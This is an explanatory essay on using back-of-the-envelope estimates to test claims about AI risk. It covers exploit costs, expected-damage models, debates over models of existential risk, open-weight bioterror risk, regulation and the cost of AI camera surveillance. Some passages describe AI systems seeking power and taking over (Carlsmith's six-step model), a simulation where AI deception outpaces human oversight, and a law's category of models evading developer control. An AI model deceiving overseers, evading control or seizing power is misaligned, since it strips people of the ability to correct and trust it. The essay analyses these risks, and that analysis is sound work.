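# Public estimates of what AI-enabled attacks and automated capabilities would cost

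## How a rough estimate tests a claim about AI

People who build, study or regulate AI systems often make claims about what those systems make possible, such as surveillance of a whole country or a computer break-in for a few dollars. One way to check such a claim is to make a rough estimate by splitting an unknown quantity into a few factors, giving each an approximate value and multiplying them. Physicists call this a Fermi estimate, after Enrico Fermi, but it is more widely known as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. More elaborate versions add expert surveys and computer simulation but still depend on multiplying factors.

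Nobody could disprove the claim "AI makes this attack cheap" as it stands. Cheap might mean $5 or $50,000, the attacker might be a teenager or an intelligence service, and the speaker may mean one attack or a year of them. A rough estimate can answer a narrower question, such as how many dollars a criminal group of five, using AI models now on sale, spends over one year for each working exploit it obtains. (An exploit is code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a software flaw.) That question has a unit, an actor and a period. If "cheap" is also given a threshold, such as under $1,000 per exploit, the claim can turn out to be wrong.

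Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also object to the word "significantly". If a forecaster predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures do not move, someone has to find the bad input, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise creates no such obligation. They cite a binding threshold from aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

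### Splitting a quantity into factors

On 16 July 1945 Fermi stood about ten miles from Trinity, the first nuclear test, and dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. They shifted by about two and a half metres, and he estimated from this that the explosion was equivalent to 10 kilotons of TNT. He left no record of his calculation, but *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs how he might have done it. The shift gives the speed of the moving air, about 3.4 metres a second, and the speed gives the energy left in the blast wave at that distance, about 1.5 kilotons. By the theory then current at Los Alamos, roughly 15% of the bomb's energy would still be in the wave, which gives a total of 10 kilotons. Modern values are 21 to 25 kilotons, part of which left as radiation and never entered the blast. Fermi's estimate was low by a factor of about two, but the error hardly mattered,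 because even a lower bound of that size showed that the bomb had worked. A wrong value for a single factor could have mattered much more. A numerical calculation in a 1947 Los Alamos review implies that only about 1.6% of the energy would still be in the wave, and Katz shows that with this share Fermi would have got an impossible 90 kilotons from the same measurement.

When a factor has not been measured, the usual method is to estimate it from a lower and an upper bound. OpenStax's *Estimates and Fermi Calculations*, a textbook chapter, does this for the mass of a moose, which is surely more than a person's (about 100 kg) and less than a car's (about 1,000 kg). The chapter then takes the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds, and gets about 300 kg. The ordinary average would lean heavily towards the upper bound. If an AI system's success rate on a task is between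 0.5% and 50%, the geometric mean is 5% and the ordinary average is about 25%, so every cost that depends on the rate will differ by a factor of five.

According to *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, an online essay, splitting an estimate into factors helps only when their combined error is smaller than the error of a direct guess at the whole, which is a reason to choose factors one knows something about. Murray and colleagues warn that with too many factors, specialists who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so that the product of their answers describes no attack that any of them had in mind.

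### Four questions in one claim

"AI makes this attack cheap" can stand for any of these:

1. Can an AI system carry out the attack at all?
2. What does one success cost?
3. Does the attack pay?
4. How much harm should the public expect from such attacks in a year?

Claims that a use of AI is possible, cheap or profitable are different, but people move from one to another without noticing. A single demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not how many times the system failed first. An estimate of what it would cost to have AI watch every camera in the United States doesn't show whether anyone could get the footage. An attack can also be possible and cheap without earning the attacker anything.

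### What one success costs

The cost per success is total spending, failures and checking included, divided by the number of successes. For repeated attempts at the same thing it comes to:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / success rate

The cost per attempt is the cost of running the AI system once, whether or not the attempt succeeds. AI companies mostly charge by the token, a unit of text or image data (about three quarters of a word in English text), so the cost is roughly the number of tokens in a run times the price per token. An attacker using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, pays for computers and electricity instead.

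Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run costs $20 and that 5% of runs yield a working exploit. The attacker needs 20 runs on average and pays $20 / 0.05 = $400 per success, before the cost of checking which result works. If a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result, the cost rises to ($20 + $10) / 0.05 = $600. If each check takes two hours, the cost is $2,800, of which only $400 is for the AI.

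These are averages, so some attackers will need more runs than others. An attacker who stops after 20 runs has a 36% chance of having no successes. To be 95% sure of at least one, an attacker needs 59 runs, which cost $1,180, not counting the cost of checking the results.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio, without a separate term for checking, to compare AI models on arithmetic, knowledge and mathematics problems. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with a human expert as the fallback, the expected cost of a correct answer was $14.67 with the lightweight GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, which cost more per token but succeeded more often. The ratio is infinite when the success rate is zero, so the cost estimate also depends on whether a model can solve the problem at all.

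Their formula assumes independent attempts at a single problem, so it may not apply to a success rate averaged over many targets. A 5% success rate across 100 programs could mean that the system always breaks into five of them and never into the other 95. In that case, an attacker who will accept any victim still pays $400 per success, but one who wants a particular program either succeeds on the first $20 attempt or never does.

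A cost per success also needs to be compared with the cost of not using AI. Erol and colleagues compare the model's cost with the price of a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right. The break-even point is the value of an input at which using AI costs the attacker as much as not using it. Suppose a freelancer would deliver the same exploit for $3,000, and each AI run costs $30, including the ten-minute check. The break-even success rate is then 1%, and below that rate hiring the freelancer is cheaper.

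### Whether the attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a deliberately simple model:

value = (profit per exploit × number of users affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

In this model, a $600 exploit loses the attacker $350 if the program has 50 users worth $5 each, and gains $24,400 if it has 5,000 such users. The cost per success is the same in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to predict whether the attack will happen. Carlini and colleagues use the model to explain why criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

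Security researchers made the general point well before current AI models existed. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, observes that criminals who prey on internet users have finite gains and non-zero costs, and must make a profit on average. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, gives the example that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. If each name costs $1 to find and one in 10,000 opens an account worth $1,000 (the numbers are again invented), a million names cost $1 million and bring in $100,000. Only the cost of the search protects these people, and an AI system that could find a name for less than ten cents would remove that protection. The argument applies to attackers who need a profit, but a spy service or a terrorist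 may be willing to lose money.

### How much harm to expect in a year

A profitable attack may still do little damage if hardly anyone tries it. Expected damage is the probability of each outcome times its size, summed over the outcomes: a 1% chance of losing $10 million together with a 10% chance of losing $100,000 comes to $110,000. To estimate it for a whole society takes a risk model, a structured account of how a capability leads to harm, with a number attached to each step. Murray and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An invented case:

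| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $6 million |

The $2 million is the baseline, the risk without the AI system. Uplift is the improvement that AI assistance brings to an attacker's chance of success, number of attacks or choice of targets. Here, AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, which triples the risk to $6 million. The marginal risk, the amount the AI system adds to the baseline, is $4 million, so attributing the whole $6 million to AI would overstate its contribution by half.

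None of these inputs, such as the number of criminal groups, can be worked out from a model's test score. Murray and colleagues object that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, when a capability is only the source of a risk.

Many of the inputs have no direct data, so modellers use expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists estimate the missing numbers. A typical question from Murray and colleagues is roughly: if this is the hardest coding task that an AI model can solve, how likely is it that a cybercrime group with full access to the model could develop this type of malware? Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them, then discusses the answers with the others and may revise. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate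 forecasts in scored tournaments, also take part, to question the experts' reasoning. The process takes up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, and the panels are small. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for the risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

To test their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but he was one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than supplying the right number when nobody knows it. The method is also young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, finds only a few publications that could serve as a foundation for the approach.

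### How errors combine

Suppose an estimate multiplies five numbers, each with about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true value. If all five are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. That is unlikely when the errors are independent, because some numbers will usually be too high and others too low. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the typical error in a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms when the errors are independent. The typical combined error is therefore a factor of 3 raised to the power √5, or about 12.

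An estimate that may be off by a factor of twelve is often good enough to test a claim, though it is useless for many other purposes. Suppose someone claims that an attack costs less than $1,000, and the five-factor estimate is $10 million. Even if every factor overstates the cost threefold, the attack still costs about $41,000, so the claim fails. An estimate of $5,000 would not have settled the question, because errors of the same size could bring the cost below $1,000.

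All this depends on the errors being independent. If every input comes from the same enthusiastic vendor, the errors point the same way and 243 becomes the relevant figure. Links between the factors cause a similar problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not connect the number of attackers with the chance of success, although an attack that works more often would probably attract more attackers. If the improved odds in the table above drew in another 100 groups, expected damage with AI would be $9 million instead of $6 million. Accounting for error also cannot correct an estimate that leaves out a factor.

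Multiplying best guesses can also mislead. If two independent factors are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 20, each has a median of 10, and multiplying the medians gives 100. But the nine equally likely products are 1, 10, 10, 20, 20, 100, 200, 200 and 400, which have a median of 20 and a mean of about 107. The median is low because the low value is a tenth of the middle one, while the high value is only twice the middle one. The few large products raise the mean. Rounding can also change the result, since five factors of 1.4 multiply to about 5.4, but to 1 if each is first rounded to 1. For both reasons, a reader who multiplies the rounded inputs in a published table may not recover the published result. For example, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) reports a baseline of 2,000 deaths a year, apparently a median, but its rounded inputs multiply to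 3,750.

The remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times, drawing the inputs at random from their uncertainty ranges, and the analyst reads off the spread of results. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how much this can change the answer. It imagines nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, whose product is the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. If every factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 with intelligent life and almost no chance of having none. When the factors were drawn at random instead, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21% of the time.

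They also recombined the values that astronomers had published for the factors in a standard formula for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The median result was 100 and the mean was 53 million. Both numbers correctly summarise the same simulation, but they give very different impressions of the galaxy. The effect is milder with the five threefold factors above, but if their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is still about 20 times the median. Expected damage is a mean, so a few terrible and improbable outcomes can make up most of it. Surveys of experts capture those outcomes worst. Murray and colleagues think their own method probably understates the total wherever rare disasters dominate, and they advise modelling such disasters separately.

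## Who asks for the numbers, and what they are told

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote an essay for his blog, Marginal Revolution, on existential risk from AI, the risk that it will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The essay, which reappeared in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, describes AI as the first truly radical technological change in most living people's lifetimes. Cowen argues that nobody knows what will follow AI, just as nobody knew at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era what would follow. He calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and wants the world to go ahead with AI.

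The blogger Scott Alexander objected, in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, that not knowing how something will go is no reason to expect it to go well. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would not relax just because nobody could predict what it would do. Alexander looks for a sounder argument in Cowen's essay and rejects three candidates. The first is that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the baseline risk of extinction is close to zero. But someone else could count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, and put the baseline near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a probability of 1%, but anyone can lower that number by listing more outcomes. The third is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Doctors made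 that mistake with the new coronavirus when they said there was no evidence that it spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it did.

Alexander is right that "we cannot know" doesn't support the conclusion that AI is safe or that it is unsafe, but it doesn't support his own figure either. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33% and asks Cowen for a number, but he offers no factors that multiply to 33%. He also proposes that a statement we know nothing about should be given a probability of 50%. This has the same weakness as the list of a hundred outcomes, since three incompatible statements about the future of AI can't all have a probability of 50%.

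### Cowen's request for a model

In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, Cowen recounts asking GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is fairly high. GPT-4 named a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which qualifies. People Cowen expected to know of such a paper didn't name one either. He wrote that if the chance of catastrophe is 99%, 80% or even 30%, there should be "some kind of modeled demonstration of the basic mechanics and interlocking pieces". He added that the absence of such a paper does not make the claims wrong.

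This request is hard to reconcile with the March essay. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can write the model, so its absence is poor evidence about the risk. The request makes more sense for people who give high estimates, because anyone who puts the risk at 80% is claiming to know a great deal and should be able to show how they know it.

In May Cowen repeated the complaint on the podcast EconTalk. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reproduces the host's summary, which says that people who fear AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, then publicised a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly agree by 15 October 2023 that someone had built such a model.

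Some readers of the challenge thought it unreasonable. One asked what model could have shown, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. This is a fair point about the limits of data, though an observer at the time would also have had no good grounds for saying 80%. Another reader offered $300 for a model of one input, how much more capable a system becomes as it invests more in improving itself. A third wrote a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned with human wishes until their skill at deception overtakes human oversight. The reader reported that Cowen agreed the simulation was cool but not evidence.

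### A model with six inputs

The fullest attempt that year was *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article with an interactive calculator. Its framework comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. The systems in question can plan, understand their strategic situation and match or exceed people in important skills. The user picks a period, such as the years to 2070, and estimates six probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

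1. It becomes feasible to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that do not seek power in unwanted ways are much harder to build than superficially useful ones that do.
4. People deploy the dangerous kind anyway, and it causes a large global catastrophe.
5. The human response fails to stop it from taking over completely.
6. The takeover destroys or severely curtails humanity's potential.

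The calculator multiplies the six probabilities, and the example in the article gives 0.37%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation Carlsmith wrote for, asked other researchers for their probabilities in 2022, and the median of their results is 9.15%, about 25 times as much. Modest disagreements about each step can produce such gaps. Someone who gives every step a 40% chance gets 0.4%, while someone who gives every step 67% gets 9%. Reaching Alexander's 33% requires about 83% on every step.

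The model also represents the reviewers' disagreement by fitting a curve to their answers for each step and running a Monte Carlo simulation. Under one setting, about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17%, and a twentieth above 27%. Carlsmith's original probabilities multiply to 5%. When the modellers add wide uncertainty around those probabilities, the median result drops to about 0.75%, which might suggest that being less sure of the inputs lowers the risk.

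If the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero, a person deciding what to do faces a risk of 5%, which is the mean. The mean hardly moves as the uncertainty grows, so the spread doesn't matter much to that decision. The spread did matter to Sandberg and colleagues, who were asking how likely an empty galaxy was.

Choosing which events to multiply is harder. The article contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which six things must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, with the view that catastrophe is the default unless several things go right. On the second view, if survival needs six solutions and each has a 67% chance of arriving in time, humanity has a 9% chance of surviving. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which view is right. The calculator lets users combine Carlsmith's result with broader considerations, such as the track record of past predictions of doom, but they must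 choose the weights themselves.

The modellers argue that an explicit model can still help people who disagree. They cite the dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where a model led 20 of 22 organisations to back the same plan after decades of deadlock. The parties to that dispute could at least inspect the platforms. For AI catastrophe, the modellers concede that expert opinions differ so much that any expected benefit calculated from their average would be hard to defend.

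In the comments, one supporter thought that the model met Cowen's request. The supporter argued that technical steps can be modeled technically, while political steps call for experts and war games, just as nobody expects an equation for the chance of a war over Taiwan. Another reader replied that economists distinguish models from surveys. This reader guessed that Cowen wanted to see the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AI systems themselves, and how catastrophe follows from them. The calculator takes as an input the claim that misaligned AI can cause a catastrophe, which is the claim Cowen wanted someone to derive.

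Participants in a workshop on the model also found that its required intermediate stage of $1 trillion in damage didn't fit a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. They noted that some AI systems might be well aligned and help with the defence, so a single probability for the later steps has to average over very different scenarios.

Two years later, in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen claimed vindication. He praised a critique of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, by a blogger called titotal, and took the episode as proof that the field needs formal modelling and peer review. One of titotal's complaints was that the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a growth curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years, even if current AI systems could manage only tasks lasting nanoseconds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz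 replied in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that titotal, a physicist, was holding the forecast to the standards of physics, although people have to make decisions before a model of that quality exists.

Mowshowitz also thought it odd to argue that a forecast should be submitted to a journal because it was flawed. A reader replied that referees would have caught the flaws before publication. Journals may be unwilling to review such work, however. An economist who co-wrote a formal paper on existential risk and growth reported that editors had rejected it seven times without sending it to referees.

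By September 2026, according to Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Cowen had instead challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. Investment returns can test their views on AI progress, but are a poor test of their views on extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the winnings.

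### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that if anyone could download a model with that ability, perhaps 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than if companies kept such models behind good safeguards. Most of this marginal risk comes from a small chance of a pandemic.

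Greenblatt says COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. At exactly 0.1%, that would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stresses that a few extreme outcomes could dominate the estimate and that one well-publicised attack might inspire others, but he doesn't put numbers on either. He doesn't derive the 0.1% either, but says it depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are and that he believes relevant experts would give a similar estimate.

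Vasco Grilo asked in the comments whether any model supported the figure, and offered a check of his own. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year. For the population of 2025, that gives:

0.0287% × 8.23 billion = 2.36 million deaths a year

100,000 / 2.36 million = 4.2%

Greenblatt's claim therefore amounts to a rise of about 4% in expected deaths from epidemics. Grilo had little idea whether that was too low or too high. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, but that he thought they were not yet public. (Righetti's 2025 model of bioterrorism by lone attackers is of this general kind.)

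Grilo's average can help identify absurd claims. A prediction of 100 million extra deaths a year, for example, would be more than forty times the historical toll. A rise of 4% is plausible but too small to detect in the record. If such models had existed since 1900 and had added a 0.1% chance of a COVID-sized pandemic each year, there would still have been an 88% chance of no such extra pandemic by the end of 2023. At 0.33% a year, that chance would have been 66%.

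The average is also less reliable than one might expect from 124 years of data. By a common estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive. If so, that one pandemic accounts for roughly three quarters of Grilo's figure, and a record starting in 1920 would give a far lower one. Nearly all the recorded deaths also came from natural outbreaks, so the data contain almost no information about how many people want to start a pandemic or how often they would succeed with help from AI.

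Other readers questioned the inputs. On LessWrong, where *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* also appeared, one noted that the security expert Bruce Schneier had run a contest for cheap and devastating terrorist plots. The reader said that it produced plenty of ideas, yet hardly any terrorists try to maximise damage in this way. Greenblatt agreed that their scarcity lowers the risk considerably, but doubted that anyone could rule out a handful of slightly competent attempts, which is all his low probability requires. Another reader asked how he had arrived at 0.1% and thought it too low.

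Greenblatt did not conclude that people worried about AI should campaign against releasing such models. He values the damage from 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion, using $1 million to $10 million per death, and doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. But he also thinks that open-weight models help outside researchers make later AI systems safer, and that those later systems will, in expectation, kill about 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. Open weights would therefore make up for 100,000 deaths if they reduced that larger risk by just one part in 16,000.

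When the stakes are this high, almost any assumed benefit to safety research outweighs the harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that he does not fully justify the benefit, and that open weights could also increase the larger risk by speeding up AI progress in general. One commenter questioned the benefit, having found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They mostly used much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time.

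### Separating the added risk from the baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. Their baseline includes search engines and closed AI systems. Greenblatt's post covers some of the steps much better than others:

| Step | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Amateurs make and release a pandemic pathogen |
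| Assess the existing risk | No figure; Grilo gives one for all epidemics |
| Assess existing defences | Screening of DNA orders and other biosecurity, both too weak |
| Give evidence of marginal risk | Somewhat more than 0.1% a year, without a derivation |
| Assess how easily society can defend against the new risk | Leaving virology out of the training data might cut the risk two- or threefold; strict screening of DNA orders might remove most of it |
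| State uncertainty and assumptions | The number of competent bioterrorists; whether one attack inspires others |

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing and disinformation to bioweapons and sexual imagery made without consent. They found that much of this research was not enough to show how much open models add to existing dangers. In the bioweapons study, for instance, participants tried to get a model without safeguards to guide them towards the 1918 influenza virus. No comparison group tried to do this using only the internet, so the experiment could show that the model gave dangerous answers but not that it helped participants more than the internet would have. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily wrong. Without the comparison, the marginal risk is unknown and may still be large.

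An assessor who wants to know how much risk AI has added needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, as well as with its predecessor. If each of ten successive models raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

### The case against probabilities of catastrophe

A researcher can study phishing by recruiting a comparison group and counting clicks, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no earlier event is similar enough to the arrival of very advanced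 AI. The second is to derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid on a known path, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not make their estimate of a rare disaster reliable. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which for an event that doesn't happen is the square of the probability the forecaster gave it. A forecaster who says 1% loses 0.0001 points, and one who says 0.01% loses 0.00000001. Both will make far larger errors on ordinary questions, so even hundreds of scored forecasts may not show which of them is better at judging rare disasters. Yet a hundredfold difference in probability matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research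 Institute, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

The best reply is that a government acts on a probability even when it declines to state one. Alexander and Mowshowitz each made versions of this point when arguing with Cowen and titotal. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion a year and would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 0.2%. A legislator who votes against it because of the cost is treating the chance as lower than that, even if no one has written the number down. Critics can at least attack an explicit estimate, as titotal did with *AI 2027*.

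Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to look for policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, including a negligible risk. This works well for cheap measures with other benefits, such as better screening of DNA orders, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. It doesn't help with a measure that is worth its cost at 3% but wasteful at 0.38%, because the legislator still has to choose between the estimates. Their objection is strongest against a single probability of extinction, and much weaker against estimates such as the cost of an exploit or the number of phishing victims, where most of the factors can be counted.

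### What regulators require

Regulators have so far asked for less than Cowen did. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each such risk, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A company could give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or only a label such as "moderate" or a table entry that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". It can therefore comply without publishing, or even making, a numerical estimate.

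The Code also requires companies to define levels of risk at which they must take further precautions. These levels must be measurable, but they are based primarily on what a model can do, and estimates of the resulting harm are optional. Murray and colleagues' complaint about the companies' own frameworks applies here too.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, does put numbers on the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

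- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law requires large developers to publish how they assess whether their models could pose such a risk, and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. But it sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". A one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance both concern an incident above the threshold, although the expected deaths are about 5 and 0.00005 respectively. The threshold also applies to each incident separately, so a thousand AI-assisted frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion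 of damage without any counting as a catastrophe.

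## The cost of watching every camera in the United States

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Its contract, worth up to $200 million, ruled out both uses, and the department had agreed to those terms in the summer of 2025, according to the Hoover Institution. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could force other military contractors to keep Anthropic's models out of their Pentagon work. That March, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argued that AI was about to remove the main practical limit on surveillance. The government can already get a great deal of data, but no agency has the staff to watch every camera feed or read every message.

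Patel supported this with a short calculation. He assumed 100 million surveillance cameras, one frame from each every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens a frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which he gave as the going rate for a pretty good open-weight model that can read images. Over a year that comes to:

31,536,000 seconds / 10 = 3.15 million frames per camera

3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens = 3.15 billion tokens per camera

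3.15 billion tokens × $0.10 per million = $315 per camera

$315 × 100 million cameras = $31.5 billion

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. The US intelligence agencies spend roughly $100 billion a year, so the bill would be large but not unthinkable. Human watchers would cost far more. If a guard earns $20 an hour and can watch 20 screens, each camera costs $8,760 a year to monitor, and watching every camera in the country would take about 21 million full-time guards. Nobody could hire that many people, which is the limit Patel has in mind.

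### Changing the inputs

The number of cameras affects the estimate least. Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021* reports a forecast by the research firm IHS Markit that the US total would grow from 70 million in 2018 to 85 million in 2021. Growth at the same pace would give 110 million in 2026, so Patel's 100 million is reasonable. With 70 million cameras, the cost would be $22 billion.

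His figure of 1,000 tokens a frame is also reasonable. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, in a copy from June 2025, gives 258 tokens for one frame of video and 1,290 for a still image 1,024 pixels square. Using the first figure lowers the bill to $8 billion, and using the second raises it to $41 billion.

The price is more doubtful. In August 2026 Google still listed an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 10 cents per million input tokens. But when Patel wrote, Google was charging 25 cents for the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which would make the bill $79 billion. By August its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, cost 30 cents, which would make it $95 billion. Customers who can wait for their results pay half. Using the low value of every input so far (70 million cameras, 258 tokens, and 5 cents for the old model at the half-price rate) gives $2.8 billion,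 and using the high values gives $122 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be off in the same direction.

Patel also counts only the cost of the model's input. If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote a 50-token note (roughly a long sentence) about each frame, that would add $39 billion, because its output costs $2.50 per million tokens.

A much larger figure comes from a different way of processing video. The developer sohamrj, in *Gemini can now natively embed video, so I built sub-second video search*, described a tool for searching dashcam footage, built on Google's model Gemini Embedding 2. The model turns each clip into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, and does the same to a typed query such as "green car cutting me off". The tool then looks for the clip whose numbers are closest to the query's. The developer put the cost at about $2.50 per hour of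 footage. For 100 million cameras running all year, that is:

100 million × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $2.2 trillion

A reader on the forum Hacker News asked where the $2.50 came from. Another saw that the code sent five frames a second and calculated a cost of $14.22 an hour. sohamrj replied that Google's system takes only one frame a second from any video, whatever the software sends. The project's instructions now give $2.84 an hour, which is 3,600 frames at $0.00079 each, and the price per frame matches Google's price list. At that rate, the national bill is $2.5 trillion.

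This is 79 times Patel's figure because it is based on ten times as many frames, at one a second, and each frame costs 7.9 times as much as Patel's hundredth of a cent. Google charges much less, $0.00012, for a frame submitted as a still image. At that price, one image every ten seconds would cost $38 billion, which is close to Patel's total, though for a different product.

| Inputs (100 million cameras unless stated) | Cost per year |
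|---|---|
| Patel's own | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| 258 tokens a frame | $8 billion |
| 1,290 tokens a frame | $41 billion |
| 30 cents per million tokens | $95 billion |
| 30 cents, plus a 50-token note on each frame | $134 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| Embeddings, one still image every ten seconds | $38 billion |
| Embeddings, one video frame a second | $2.5 trillion |

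Most of the spread comes from how often the system checks each camera. With ten seconds between frames, a street camera would miss many people and cars, because a person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in that time and a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 134. The system would do better with people who sit in a café or queue at a bank.

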